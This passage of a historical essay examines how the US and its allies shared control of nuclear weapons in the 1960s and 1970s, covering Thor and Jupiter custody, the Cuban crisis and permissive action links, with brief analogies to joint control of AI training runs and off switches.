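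Cross apparently did this without consulting the Americans. He could not have hidden it, because American officers were on every site and reported to the 7th Air Division, which was in touch with Strategic Air Command. But historians have found no sign that anyone senior in Washington knew. Kennedy received reports on the alert state of the Jupiter missiles and of seven British bombers under NATO command, but none on the Thors. Many years later, Cross said he had tried throughout the crisis to reach both Strategic Air Command and the Air Ministry, and nobody had answered. He was at least partly mistaken, since Pike spoke to him on the 27th.

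Historians have also argued over whether Cross went beyond his authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear accidents, suspected that senior civilians did not fully know what was happening. He thought the commander's interest in readiness had worked against the politicians' interest in safety. Twigge and Scott reject this, because the rules allowed the commander-in-chief to declare Alert Condition 3 without asking ministers, and because Pike had called Cross straight after seeing Macmillan.

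They seem to be right on the narrow question of authority, but it is harder to say whether Macmillan got what he had asked for. He had said he did not want Bomber Command alerted, and two hours later it was on precautionary alert. Scott concedes that nobody knows what the Prime Minister understood about the different alert states or how much he learned afterwards.

Parts of the force may have gone further than the formal order. Michael Robinson, who commanded a squadron of Victor bombers, recalled that his crews sat in their cockpits that afternoon, each aircraft carrying a thermonuclear bomb and ready to take off within five minutes. Woolven prints his account beside official logs that do not mention it. Scott accepts that the bombers reached this state and also cites evidence that crews raised some of the Thors upright, eight minutes from launch. The squadrons' logs do not record this,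 and upright missiles would have been hard to miss from outside the fence.

Cross worried that an alert would be seen. Four days later he wrote that he had been prepared to bring three-quarters of his aircraft to readiness but had not dared give the order, in case news of it upset the talks between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He had no such worry about the Thors, because putting them on alert changed nothing that an observer could see. He liked this about them, and he asked to delay their retirement, arguing that he could bring so many to readiness "at will".

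The two-key arrangement required American consent to fire a Thor but not to raise its readiness. A British commander could decide on his own to bring almost the whole force to within fifteen minutes of launch, and the countdown would have let him bring the missiles closer still before he needed the American officer to turn his key.

Keeping missiles ready to fire can do harm even if nobody fires them. Throughout the crisis, American leaders treated the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of what Moscow intended. On 26 October Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that moving any of them into a firing position would create a very serious situation. By the same reasoning, Soviet officials would have had grounds for alarm about the Thors, which were loaded, within range of Soviet territory, and at a higher state of readiness than anything in Cuba.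 Khrushchev did not mention the Thors to London or Washington, and Scott says that almost nothing is known about how Moscow saw them.

A joint rule on AI that covered only the start of a training run would leave the same gap. The company or government that ran the data centre could install the chips, assemble the data and test the code without asking its partner. By the time the partner had to decide, the run would be ready to start within minutes.

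### Macmillan's offer to immobilise the Thors

The British key gave Macmillan no say in whether the United States would attack Cuba, the decision most likely to start a war that weekend. Kennedy had promised to telephone him before doing anything drastic. Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that the promise did not mean Britain would be consulted. Macmillan looked for something else he could contribute and thought of the Thors.

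Macmillan could already keep every Thor on the ground, but Khrushchev could not check whether Britain would do so. Any offer to the Soviet Union therefore had to be something outsiders could see. Late on 26 October, Macmillan telephoned Kennedy and suggested immobilising the Thors while a conference met, to help the Russians save face. In a letter confirming the idea, he added that the United Nations would supervise the immobilisation. Kennedy promised to "put that into the machinery", but he worried that "too many dismantlings" would draw attention to the American missiles in Turkey and Italy.

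British experts had worked out a method for missiles like those in Cuba. The owners would move the missiles off their launch ramps and keep them under cover some distance away, so inspectors would only need to watch the ramps. The experts argued that this would reduce Soviet readiness only slightly, because the missiles normally needed four to eight hours of preparation anyway. Britain would have given up more readiness under "similar arrangements", since the Thors were at 15 minutes' readiness.

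On the 27th Macmillan sent Kennedy a draft message to Khrushchev. In it, Britain offered to immobilise the Thors for the length of a standstill in which the Soviet Union would stop work on the Cuban sites, send no more missiles and make the existing ones inoperable under United Nations authority, while the United States would lift its blockade and take no action against Cuba. Sir Patrick Dean, by then Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, had authority to raise the Thors with the acting Secretary-General, U Thant, but did not mention them when the two met that day.

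Kennedy was unhappy with the proposal. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told London overnight that it was "not yet right" and that the Thors might be worth bargaining with later, if things got worse. Macmillan's own circle was also growing doubtful about the plan. His press secretary wrote of its "appeasement flavour", and Caccia argued strongly against anything that might make Britain look like the first to give in. On Sunday the 28th Moscow Radio announced that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba. Macmillan did not know that Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

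Bundy later guessed that Kennedy had wanted to keep the offer in reserve, while Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary, thought Kennedy's reply had been a polite refusal. Macmillan would not have given up much, because the British government had decided in July 1962 to retire the Thors and had announced it in August, two months before the crisis. It was retiring them because they stood above ground and a Soviet attack would probably have destroyed them before anyone could use them in reply. Ministers turned down Cross's request for a delay, and the missiles left on schedule.

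## Jupiter missiles and allied aircraft: where American control was weak

The United States made much the same arrangement with its allies on the continent as it had with Britain over Thor. Italy and Turkey took Jupiter missiles, and several allied air forces trained to drop American bombs. Almost from the start, American officials doubted that the United States could keep its share of control over these weapons.

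The fullest description of the sites dates from April 1962. A party from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed nuclear weapons, spent two weeks visiting ten installations to see whether the weapons were secure. Two State Department observers went too, and one of them wrote the account, now the National Security Archive's *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). Censors cut most country names from the declassified copy, but the details often show which country he meant.

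### Who could fire a Jupiter

Italy had 30 Jupiters at ten launch positions, and Turkey had 15 at five. At each position three missiles stood upright day and night with their warheads on and their targets set, ready to launch in 15 minutes. The host state's guards controlled the gate and patrolled among the missiles. The only American on foot was usually an air policeman who carried a pistol for his own protection. The Air Force called him a "custodial agent" and insisted that he was not a guard. His job was to keep the three warheads in sight and report anything odd to an American officer in the launching van.

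Accounts differ on how much of a partner the host country was. Ramey, who worked for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, described the missiles in 1960 as foreign-owned. An Italian official wrote in early 1963 that any use was "subject to the consensus of both Governments" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2023). But in April 1962 one of the two hosts, almost certainly Turkey, was still waiting for its own first crews, although its missiles were already armed and ready, so Americans may have held both keys there for a while.

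The American officer in the van carried three keys, each of which unlocked the fueling and final preparation of one missile. A separate firing key stayed in a safe until an authenticated order arrived from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe. Censors removed the words identifying who knew the safe's combination, but it was presumably the host country's officer.

The American officer could refuse to launch, but his refusal depended on a lock in a van. The observer thought that a determined crew, once they had got the officer out of the way, could eventually reach the electrical circuit and launch. The Pentagon was considering replacing the key with a combination lock, but the observer thought this would only have delayed the crew. The crew probably could not choose a new target, because a special American staff at SHAPE did those calculations, so rebels who captured a Jupiter probably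 could not have aimed it at their own capital.

The Americans also could not reach their own warheads on their own, because the missile had to be lowered first and the host's crew controlled the lowering equipment. The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". He thought the Justice Department's first description, "joint custody", was fairer than "exclusive", the word Washington had used to Moscow.

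He judged the security at the sites well suited to stopping everyone except a host government with a deliberate plan or local troops in a revolt. But the American key was supposed to restrain those two groups.

### Owen's warning

In 1959, before the agreement with Turkey, Henry Owen of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff warned in a top-secret memorandum that the missiles would be a commitment that "could not easily be recalled" if an irresponsible government took power there (National Security Archive, 2019). He wrote that the Turks would have a more or less permanent ability to start a general war "in haste or error". He was just as doubtful about West Germany, then another possible site. A crew might fire because it wrongly believed that a Soviet attack was coming, or because of a local clash that Washington wanted to contain.

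The United States signed the Turkish agreement anyway, on 28 October 1959, with deployment due to begin in the third quarter of 1961. By then Kennedy was President, and his administration considered cancelling the deployment. It went ahead largely because the Turkish government objected to cancellation, and partly because Kennedy's meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna had left relations with Moscow uncertain. Owen had worried about recalling missiles already in place, but the commitment was hard to withdraw even before any missiles had arrived.

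Chester Bowles, the Under Secretary of State, then asked Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary, to make sure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was bringing in "the best feasible methods of control" and had set up a group to improve them. According to the observer, the controls in place the following spring were an officer with keys and a policeman on foot.

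### The charge that custody was fictional

According to Ramey, members of the Joint Committee learned about the two-key system for Thor and Jupiter only by asking. In January 1960 the State Department asked the committee to accept a looser arrangement, which would put the Genie, an air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead, on British Lightning fighters in peacetime.

Under the proposal, a fighter could take off with the rocket after British commanders declared maximum readiness and the American command in Europe confirmed it. The pilot could fire at an aircraft once both sides had identified it as hostile. If he returned without firing, custody would "revert" to the United States, according to a legal memorandum filed with Ramey's paper. That wording implies that the United States would have given up custody. The Pentagon nonetheless argued that there would be no transfer, and that if there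 was one, the President could order it as commander-in-chief. It had not yet worked out how Americans would keep custody of a weapon mounted on a British aircraft. The committee objected so strongly that the proposal was put on hold.

Later that year five members, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The National Security Archive's 2019 account places the trip early in 1960. But a State Department official who summarised the committee's report a week after receiving it dated the trip to November and December, and the 1962 observer also wrote of late 1960.

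Holifield sent the findings to Kennedy in February 1961, with copies for the Defense and State Departments. The State Department's summary, which the National Security Archive holds, lists the main complaints:

- Too few Americans stood guard. The members wanted at least two with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided.
- American units depended on the host for transport, and needed vehicles of their own to remove warheads in an emergency and their own means of destroying them.
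- The weapons needed some new way of arming and disarming that would prevent unauthorised use.
- Turkey was too unstable for Jupiters. The members opposed building the five sites and suggested giving NATO Polaris missiles, which submarines carried, instead.

The committee's larger criticism was that American custody had become fictional. Its members thought NATO's alert procedures might break the law on custody. They listed six options, from a return to complete American possession to giving weapons to individual allies. One was the existing system, which they called "current fictional custody arrangements". They also wondered whether Washington should re-evaluate the whole alliance.

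The official who wrote the summary was unimpressed and thought the members had found what many of them hoped to find. He also saw a tension in their concerns, because they feared both that allies had too much access to the weapons and that allies might hold the United States back from using them.

The executive made its formal defence in August 1961, when State and Defense lawyers argued, in part, that Americans controlled access to the weapons and were responsible for their "guardianship and safekeeping". Eight months later the State Department's own observer found that at Air Force sites with warheads already on the weapons, the Americans neither controlled access nor kept the weapons safe. Because he had no motive to help the committee, his finding is stronger evidence for its charge than its own members' statements.

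His findings did not stop the deployments. According to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials told Holifield and senior colleagues on 1 May 1962 that Kennedy had recently decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces.

### One custodian to each aircraft

American control was weaker over allied aircraft on alert than over the Jupiters. The 1962 inspection party visited a West German air base that had F-84 fighter-bombers, American Mark 7 bombs, more than 1,000 German airmen and 56 Americans. Two F-84s were on quick reaction alert, loaded and able to take off within 15 minutes, and the number was due to rise to four in July. The Germans controlled the alert area so completely that the American inspectors needed permission from the base commander's superiors to enter it, and that permission arrived only the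 day before the visit.

One American custodian with a pistol and a German guard with a machine pistol stood beside each aircraft. The American was to shoot only to save his own life or if the German asked him to. The observer at one base had the definite impression that the Air Force had chosen its wording for these men carefully to avoid offending the host country politically.

A circle painted on the pavement around each aircraft marked an area that nobody was to enter alone. The Air Force had designed this rule for pairs of Americans who would check each other's work. But each aircraft had only one American, so the German guard had become the second man, and his duties included watching the American.

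When the crews swapped one alert aircraft for another, German troops formed a ring around the bomb and looked away while Americans made the last adjustment behind a screen. The bomb was then under a German pilot's aircraft and needed nothing more until he armed it in the air. The observer thought Air Force custody in general was better designed to keep allies from learning how the weapons worked than to stop them from using one.

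This contradicted what the Pentagon had told the committee. In January 1958 General Herbert Loper had said that Americans would keep the nuclear component until the President released it, but four years later it was in the aircraft.

The Army kept better control because its launchers did not stand loaded. It stored the warheads for Honest John rockets and eight-inch howitzers at sites that Americans controlled.

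| | Jupiter launch position | Alert aircraft, German base | Army warhead store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead on the weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who controlled the gate | Host state | German Air Force | United States |
| Americans beside the weapons | One policeman for three missiles, plus an officer in the van | One custodian per aircraft, plus an officer in a nearby building | At one site, four custodians inside the fence, two always awake |
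| Could they shoot to protect the weapon | No, only themselves | Only if the German guard asked | Yes |
| Plan for destroying the warhead | Blast the missile off its stand, then blast the warhead | Puncture the fuel tank and burn the aircraft | Explosive charges already wired; about 20 minutes at one site |

American briefing officers at one of the Jupiter bases acknowledged that it was odd for Americans to control the gate and everything inside at the warhead store, which was nearly always empty, but not at the launch positions, where the warheads sat on missiles. The observer described the safeguards as weakest "where the danger is greatest".

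American control was weaker over the allied aircraft than over the Jupiters, because the aircraft had almost no American key. A German pilot had a fuelled aircraft with a complete bomb, and only one man, with a pistol he had been ordered not to use, stood in his way. As with Thor, the main cause was the need to keep the weapons ready. The observer worried less about theft by a rogue than about an ally's forces deliberately using the weapons too early, in a crisis with the Soviet Union that the two governments wanted to handle differently.

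He suggested a device under American control that would prevent the aircraft from taking off, at least until the Pentagon had fitted code locks to the weapons. He also suggested inviting allied foreign and defence ministers to the bases to reassure them that they could order the weapons into action, which he hoped might dampen their demands for a larger nuclear role. The second suggestion was strange, because he had just reported the allies' ability to use the weapons as a danger.

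### The Turkish coup of 1960

When the Turkish army overthrew the government in May 1960, the Jupiters had not yet arrived, but American nuclear bombs had been in Turkey since February 1959 and Honest John warheads since May 1959. At the end of 1960, staff of the Joint Committee told State Department officials that coup leaders in an unstable country might seize a poorly protected weapon and threaten their rivals with it, which they called "a real threat in Turkey". They had heard that General Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, twice almost ordered all the weapons out during the coup. They had also heard a Turkish general complain at a cocktail party that NATO was only a defensive alliance and should launch a pre-emptive war at once.

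Norstad saw a record of the conversation in Paris and disputed several of its points, including the near-evacuation. He said that when the committee asked about precautions during the coup, it was told that officers had made a routine check that the standing evacuation plans were up to date. He had not known about the check at the time.

His version is plausible, and the staff were repeating something they had heard on tour. But it isn't very reassuring, because it would mean that the commander responsible for the weapons didn't know anyone was reviewing their removal while the army took over the country around them. The removal plans were also thin. In 1962 American briefers admitted that they didn't have enough aircraft to remove the weapons from all of Europe at once, so they were planning for one country at a time. Removing every Jupiter warhead from one of the two host states would have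 taken 45 hours, even with cargo aircraft from elsewhere in Europe.

The 1960 coup in Turkey exposed a weakness in dual-key control, because a key belongs to whoever runs the government. An agreement with one Turkish cabinet had put weapons on bases that different officers commanded after the coup. No weapon went missing, so neither government lost control. By 1966 General Refik Tulga, who took part in the coup, was asking Turkish officials to look into building an atomic bomb, according to an American embassy source whom the embassy's science officer thought reliable.

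Ramey proposed adding keyholders by giving joint custody to an international NATO force, with soldiers from every member state and enough Americans to protect the warheads, so that a host country's army would have neither the incentive nor the means to seize the American key. The 1962 observer similarly proposed mixing nationalities at the alert sites, so that no country's troops would be guarding the weapons from themselves. This would have made a coup harder to exploit, but it would also have given more governments a share in every weapon, which many in Congress were trying to avoid.

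### Kennedy's order to disable the Jupiters

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered that the Jupiters be destroyed or disabled rather than fired without his permission. If the United States had attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might have struck back at the missiles in Turkey, whose crews would then have had a strong reason to launch.

The men who received the order had not been well equipped to carry it out that spring. Blowing up the warheads properly would have taken about an hour and a half and more trained people than the sites had. In April the observer had listed two quicker ways to prevent a launch. Someone could shoot holes in the missile, whose skin was thin enough for a rifle bullet, and let the fuel run out, or throw a grenade into the van that held the launching equipment. Either would have stopped an unauthorised launch, but the host could still have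 taken the warheads.

The Air Force's standing rule was that the air policemen could use their pistols only in self-defence, and the order required nearly the opposite. They would also have had to carry it out in front of the host country's guards. No crew attempted a launch, so they never had to try.

A foreign keyholder to an AI off switch would also have to stop equipment on someone else's territory. American custodians under Kennedy had only firearms and explosives to do this.

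### Trading the Jupiters away

Kennedy soon had a better reason to want the missiles gone. On 27 October 1962 his brother Robert, the Attorney General, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in four or five months if the Soviet missiles left Cuba. The promise was secret. The historians Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, name the nine American officials who knew of it, who did not include Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Robert Kennedy had not mentioned the Italian missiles to Dobrynin, but removing them too would make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

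Officials who did not know about the bargain kept arguing against withdrawing the missiles. In November William Tyler, an Assistant Secretary of State, warned that withdrawing them without the agreement of the alliance, and of Italy and Turkey in particular, would expose the United States to accusations of breaking its word. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, signed Tyler's memorandum although he knew Kennedy had already made the bargain.

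The administration's cover story, which was true but incomplete, was that the Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable and that three Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace them by 1 April 1963. Officials agreed to say "replace" and avoid "withdrawal".

McNamara raised this with Turkey's defence minister, Ilhami Sancar, in December 1962. He told him that the United States had refused even to discuss with Moscow whether the Jupiters were comparable to the missiles in Cuba. Sancar answered that the real issue was Turkey's confidence in its ally, and that his country would be left in "aloneness". McNamara said he could not believe that a better weapon would depress anybody.

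In Washington on 16 January 1963, Italy's Prime Minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked both Kennedy and McNamara directly about a possible Soviet-American deal. According to his diary, both denied it. He accepted the substitution on condition that no Polaris submarines would be based in Italy. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was in Rome that month and found that "almost everyone" among the Italian leaders suspected a bargain. Some pointed to the 1 April date. Rusk responded by telling American embassies in Europe that Kissinger had no official standing and that they should discourage him.

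Italy and Turkey both understood that they would lose a share of nuclear control when the Jupiters were removed. Giulio Andreotti, the Italian defence minister, called the removal a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear defence, and said the best solution would be a two-key system for Polaris. Turkey asked to have its own men on the Polaris submarines. Washington refused, and instead offered both countries a part in choosing the Polaris missiles' targets.

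The Turkish military held out longest. To win it over, the United States promised early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, although it would hold back their bombs until they had the code locks that Kennedy now required. It also reversed planned cuts in military aid and sent the submarine *Sam Houston* to visit the port of Izmir on 14 April. Dismantling began in Italy in early April and in Turkey on the 15th. McNamara wrote to Kennedy on 25 April that the last Jupiter in Turkey had come down the day before.

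Either host could have stopped a Jupiter launch, but that veto gave them no say when the United States used the missiles as a bargaining chip. Washington formally obtained their consent to the removal, but it lied about its reasons, and the hosts had no way to check. Owen had been right that the missiles would be hard to recall. Removing them took six months and required a package of aircraft and aid, as well as the deception, which lasted much longer.

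In 1970 Ismet Inonu, who had been Prime Minister during the Cuban missile crisis, told parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of an American deal with Moscow. How it learned is still unclear. American officials did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989, when Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide it.

### Greece and Turkey, 1974

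The dual-key system rested on the assumption that the host and the United States had the same enemy. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and on the 20th Turkey invaded the island to prevent a Greek takeover. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, and they were now close to war with each other.

Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, sent an envoy to Ankara to contain the conflict. He assured James Callaghan, the British Foreign Secretary, by telephone that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". He could only have meant that Americans on the spot had taken precautions, because the agreements had no procedure for two hosts fighting one another. Neither host's key could block the use of the other's weapons, so the American half of the arrangement was the only protection either had.

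The Americans came closer to a confrontation in 1975. Congress cut off military aid to Turkey that February because of the invasion, and the Turkish government retaliated by closing American installations. It left Incirlik and Izmir open because they had NATO missions. The United States stored nuclear bombs at Incirlik.

On 9 August President Ford discussed the weapons with James Schlesinger, the Defense Secretary, and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schlesinger wanted to avoid a "nasty incident" by telling the Turks there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons. Brown reported that during the closures "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently the storage sites. He added that the Turks had behaved very responsibly so far. They made no move against the weapons.

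Brown was more worried about the American side. In 1962, an American beside a loaded German aircraft had been forbidden to fire unless a German asked him to. By 1975, an American officer in charge of a storage site had "the discretion to start shooting" if he lost contact with the outside, for instance because his telephone failed. He could fire on allied soldiers even if a few of them had only walked through the wrong gate. Brown wanted to change the instructions so that officers could fire only in "an obvious raid".

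## From guards to code locks

Rules about when a custodian may shoot matter much less if whoever takes the weapon can't use it. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists the people a PAL should stop as enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and America's allies, who were the original reason for the lock.

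Nuclear forces use two kinds of code, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. An authentication code proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the weapon. The officers at a Thor missile site waited for authentication codes, which had no effect on the warhead. A permissive action link (PAL) requires an enabling code, so even a disloyal custodian cannot arm the weapon without it.

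The need for a lock grew when the laboratories began building sealed weapons. Early weapons had a removable nuclear core. Custodians kept the cores in a hardened building with a bank-vault door, which few people could enter, as Crawford (2023) explains in a newsletter on the history of technology. The W-25, a small warhead introduced in 1957 for the Genie air-to-air rocket, was the first fully sealed design. Crews stored it assembled, so custodians could no longer keep the core separate, and a PAL replaced that barrier with a lock inside the weapon.

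### Where the idea came from

Several people have a claim to the idea of the code lock, and it is unclear who did most to push it through the government, according to *Permissive Action Link*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, seems to have thought of it in 1957 or 1958 without pursuing it. Sandia Labs, an American weapons laboratory, dates its development of the lock to 1960.

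The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also claimed credit for the idea. In September 1962 Holifield told a closed session that Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, had raised it in connection with the committee's 1960 tour of NATO bases. Agnew proposed an electronic device "with a master control held by our own people", in case a host country's officers seized the weapons in what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". These accounts are broadly compatible, since Iklé's idea had no backer and the tour gave Congress a reason to demand what the laboratories were starting to build.

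The idea also had some support in the armed forces. In 1961 a task force under General Earle Partridge recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces, and mentioned that permissive links could help. This account comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* (2020), OpEdNews' reprint of the National Security Archive's commentary on the documents.

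### Warheads before locks

Kennedy stopped sending large numbers of warheads to allied forces when he took office. According to the National Security Archive, he and McGeorge Bundy kept the halt in place until plans for the locks were under way, but did not wait for the locks themselves.

Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, briefed Holifield and his colleagues on 1 May 1962, according to a record held by the National Security Archive. He said about 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe before anyone had fitted locks, giving allied forces roughly 1,580 by July. Gilpatric argued that the United States had already encouraged its allies to acquire the aircraft and launchers, so it could not now refuse to arm them. He conceded that this was "putting the cart before the horse".

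Kennedy's conditions were that the Jupiters would get locks first, with work starting that summer if possible, and that Turkish strike aircraft would get no bombs for the time being. When a committee staff member asked whether the administration would publicly explain its custody of the bombs on alert aircraft, officials wanted to give no more detail until the locks had "made US custody more effective". That nearly conceded the committee's complaint, nine months after government lawyers had defended the existing arrangements.

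### What the locks were for

Kennedy asked Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, to review the technical side and the cost. Wiesner replied on 29 May, and Kennedy attached the reply to his order of 6 June, National Security Action Memorandum 160. Both papers are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might be meant to do, each technically harder than the one before:

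1. Stop a single psychotic individual from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least in part. He left the second aside as outside his review. On the third, he expected the available equipment to "certainly deter" troops from using weapons without authority. He did not think anyone could fully achieve the fourth until engineers developed a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

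The danger Holifield described, a revolt by a host's officers, belongs under the fourth aim, so the locks available in 1962 were weakest against the threat that had first interested the committee. That spring, the State Department's observer had worried most that an ally's forces would use the weapons too early in a crisis. The locks were better suited to that case, because a squadron in a hurry would not have had time to take a bomb apart.

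The equipment varied with the weapon. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that were hard to modify, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug until something better was ready. Custodians would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range weapons such as the Honest John, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, a tiny warhead that infantry fired from a recoilless gun. According to OpEdNews, the locks turned out to be too heavy for it.

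### Five options and a price

Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The White House memorandum gives these dates and costs:

| Option | Weapons to be locked | Finished by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert, four aircraft to a squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
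| III | All weapons for allied forces, including the British | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. Locking every weapon meant for an ally would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money went on weapons for American forces. The first option would have covered the weapons that looked most exposed for an eighth of the price. The OpEdNews commentary suggests that officials may have ruled it out because it seemed inequitable. Locking only allied weapons would have shown the allies that Washington distrusted them, and Kennedy ordered the Defense Secretary to consult the State Department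 on the political problems of having both locked and unlocked weapons in Europe. Wiesner's third aim also covered American troops, who could misuse a weapon in combat as easily as anyone else.

The committee that had pressed for locks thought this went too far. Holifield wanted locks on weapons surrounded by foreign troops, but feared they would cause "operational obstruction or delay" on American ships. He blamed Kennedy's advisers for following a principle of uniformity. When they decided not to put two-stage weapons, the more powerful kind, on allied alert aircraft, they also removed those weapons from American alert aircraft. He thought NATO had never promised to treat its members alike, and that Congress had required separate agreements so it could judge each case on its merits.

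### "Disarmed, in effect"

According to Bellovin, American officers opposed the locks because they resented the idea that the country could not trust its own forces and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to succeed Norstad as NATO's commander in Europe, set out the second objection when Holifield questioned him in September 1962. He accepted that the locks had a purpose where foreign nationals might get at the weapons. But he said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and he did not want American troops to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He warned that a device rushed into service could leave the forces "disarmed, in effect".

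Holifield had seen grounds for this worry. At one base the committee found that the Americans relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer said that better equipment would be working by the end of the year.

Wiesner had already answered part of the objection, writing that the locks were simple and that people generally agreed they would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. A headquarters that could send an order to fire could send the code with it. This holds if troops always wait for an order from above. But American presidents had delegated some authority in advance, in case an attack killed the country's leaders, and a commander with that authority could have had the right to fire without having the code.

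Much therefore depended on who kept the code. General Maxwell Taylor, a military adviser to Kennedy, apparently made this point in a memorandum that listed which level of command would hold the code among the things the developers needed to know. Holding the code near the top gives the President firm control, but the whole force may be unable to get it if communications fail. A custodian beside the weapon who holds the code always has it when he needs it, but somebody could force him to reveal it.

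Wiesner wrote in his memorandum that, if circumstances demanded it, the government could release a lock's code to the custodian in the field and return to the readiness and control that existed before the locks. This option made the locks easier for the armed forces to accept, but a single message sent early in a crisis could cancel their effect.

The generals' opposition faded when they saw the locks' military advantages. According to Bellovin, they could now place small battlefield weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The locks also let commanders keep control of weapons while scattering them in a crisis, when a concentrated stockpile makes an easy target. Lemnitzer's point about broken communications still held, but officers now had a reason to accept the risk.

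### The slow rollout

Project PAL got the highest national priority in March 1963 (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Wiesner had expected to finish everything by August 1964, but in July 1964 the Deputy Secretary of Defense sent Bundy a modified weapon-by-weapon schedule with requirements running to 1966 (Department of Defense, 1964).

The Jupiters were first in line for locks, but it is unclear whether they had them in time for the Cuban missile crisis. Sandia Labs' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* records a request for a lock on the Jupiter warhead on 24 April 1962 and a refit of existing warheads on 29 September, less than three weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. According to other accounts, the Jupiters in Turkey had no locks that October, which would make Kennedy's order to destroy or disable them easier to understand.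 The 29 September entry does not give the number or location of the refitted warheads, so engineers may have refitted some before any locked ones reached Turkey.

In 1974, when Greece and Turkey nearly went to war, the Defense Secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. According to Bellovin, some of these weapons were in Greece or Turkey, which was the kind of situation the locks were meant for. The armed forces took about two more years to finish installing the locks. Even then, many were the mechanical kind that Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. Mechanical locks still protected about half of the American weapons in Europe in 1981, and some stayed in use until 1987.

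Bellovin also repeats a claim that the Air Force had fitted the long-range missiles in the United States with locks by 1974 but had set the code to eight zeros. If that is true, the missiles met the requirement for a lock, but the locks gave almost no protection. A President can order a lock, but he relies on the people it restrains to install it and to choose a code that is hard to guess.

### How the locks improved

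In an early version of the code lock, two custodians each knew half of a four-digit number, so neither could open the lock alone. They plugged a portable device into the weapon and entered the digits, and a switch inside took up to two and a half minutes to open. A knowledgeable person with enough time could get round a lock attached to the outside of the circuitry, so designers moved it deep into the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. They also put false markings on some locks to mislead anyone without the manual.

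Later locks take six- or twelve-digit codes, and some permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They can respond to several codes, so that one message unlocks a chosen group of weapons and leaves the rest locked. Other codes test the lock, change the unlocking code or disarm the weapon. The most recent designs also have a protective skin, and cutting through it ruins the weapon.

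These features addressed Wiesner's fourth aim. A government that seized such a bomb would have the nuclear material but would need something like a weapons factory to make the bomb work again. Bellovin thinks nobody can bypass the newest type, but he worked only from published sources and says he does not know how the locks work inside. Outsiders therefore have to take the strongest claims about them largely on trust.

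The locks may also have contributed to the invention of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can check that a message is genuine but only the holder of a secret number could have produced it. A retired chief cryptographer of the U.S. National Security Agency said that Kennedy's order was the basis for the agency's invention of the system. Bellovin looked for proof and found none, but he suggests the agency could have had a reason to invent it, because someone has to be able to show later who released a code. Engineers built a prototype lock that used public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the armed forces never deployed it.

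### One government holds the code

All American nuclear bombs in Europe today have PALs (Majnemer, 2025), and the United States controls the codes. This changed the balance between the two sides of a dual-key arrangement.

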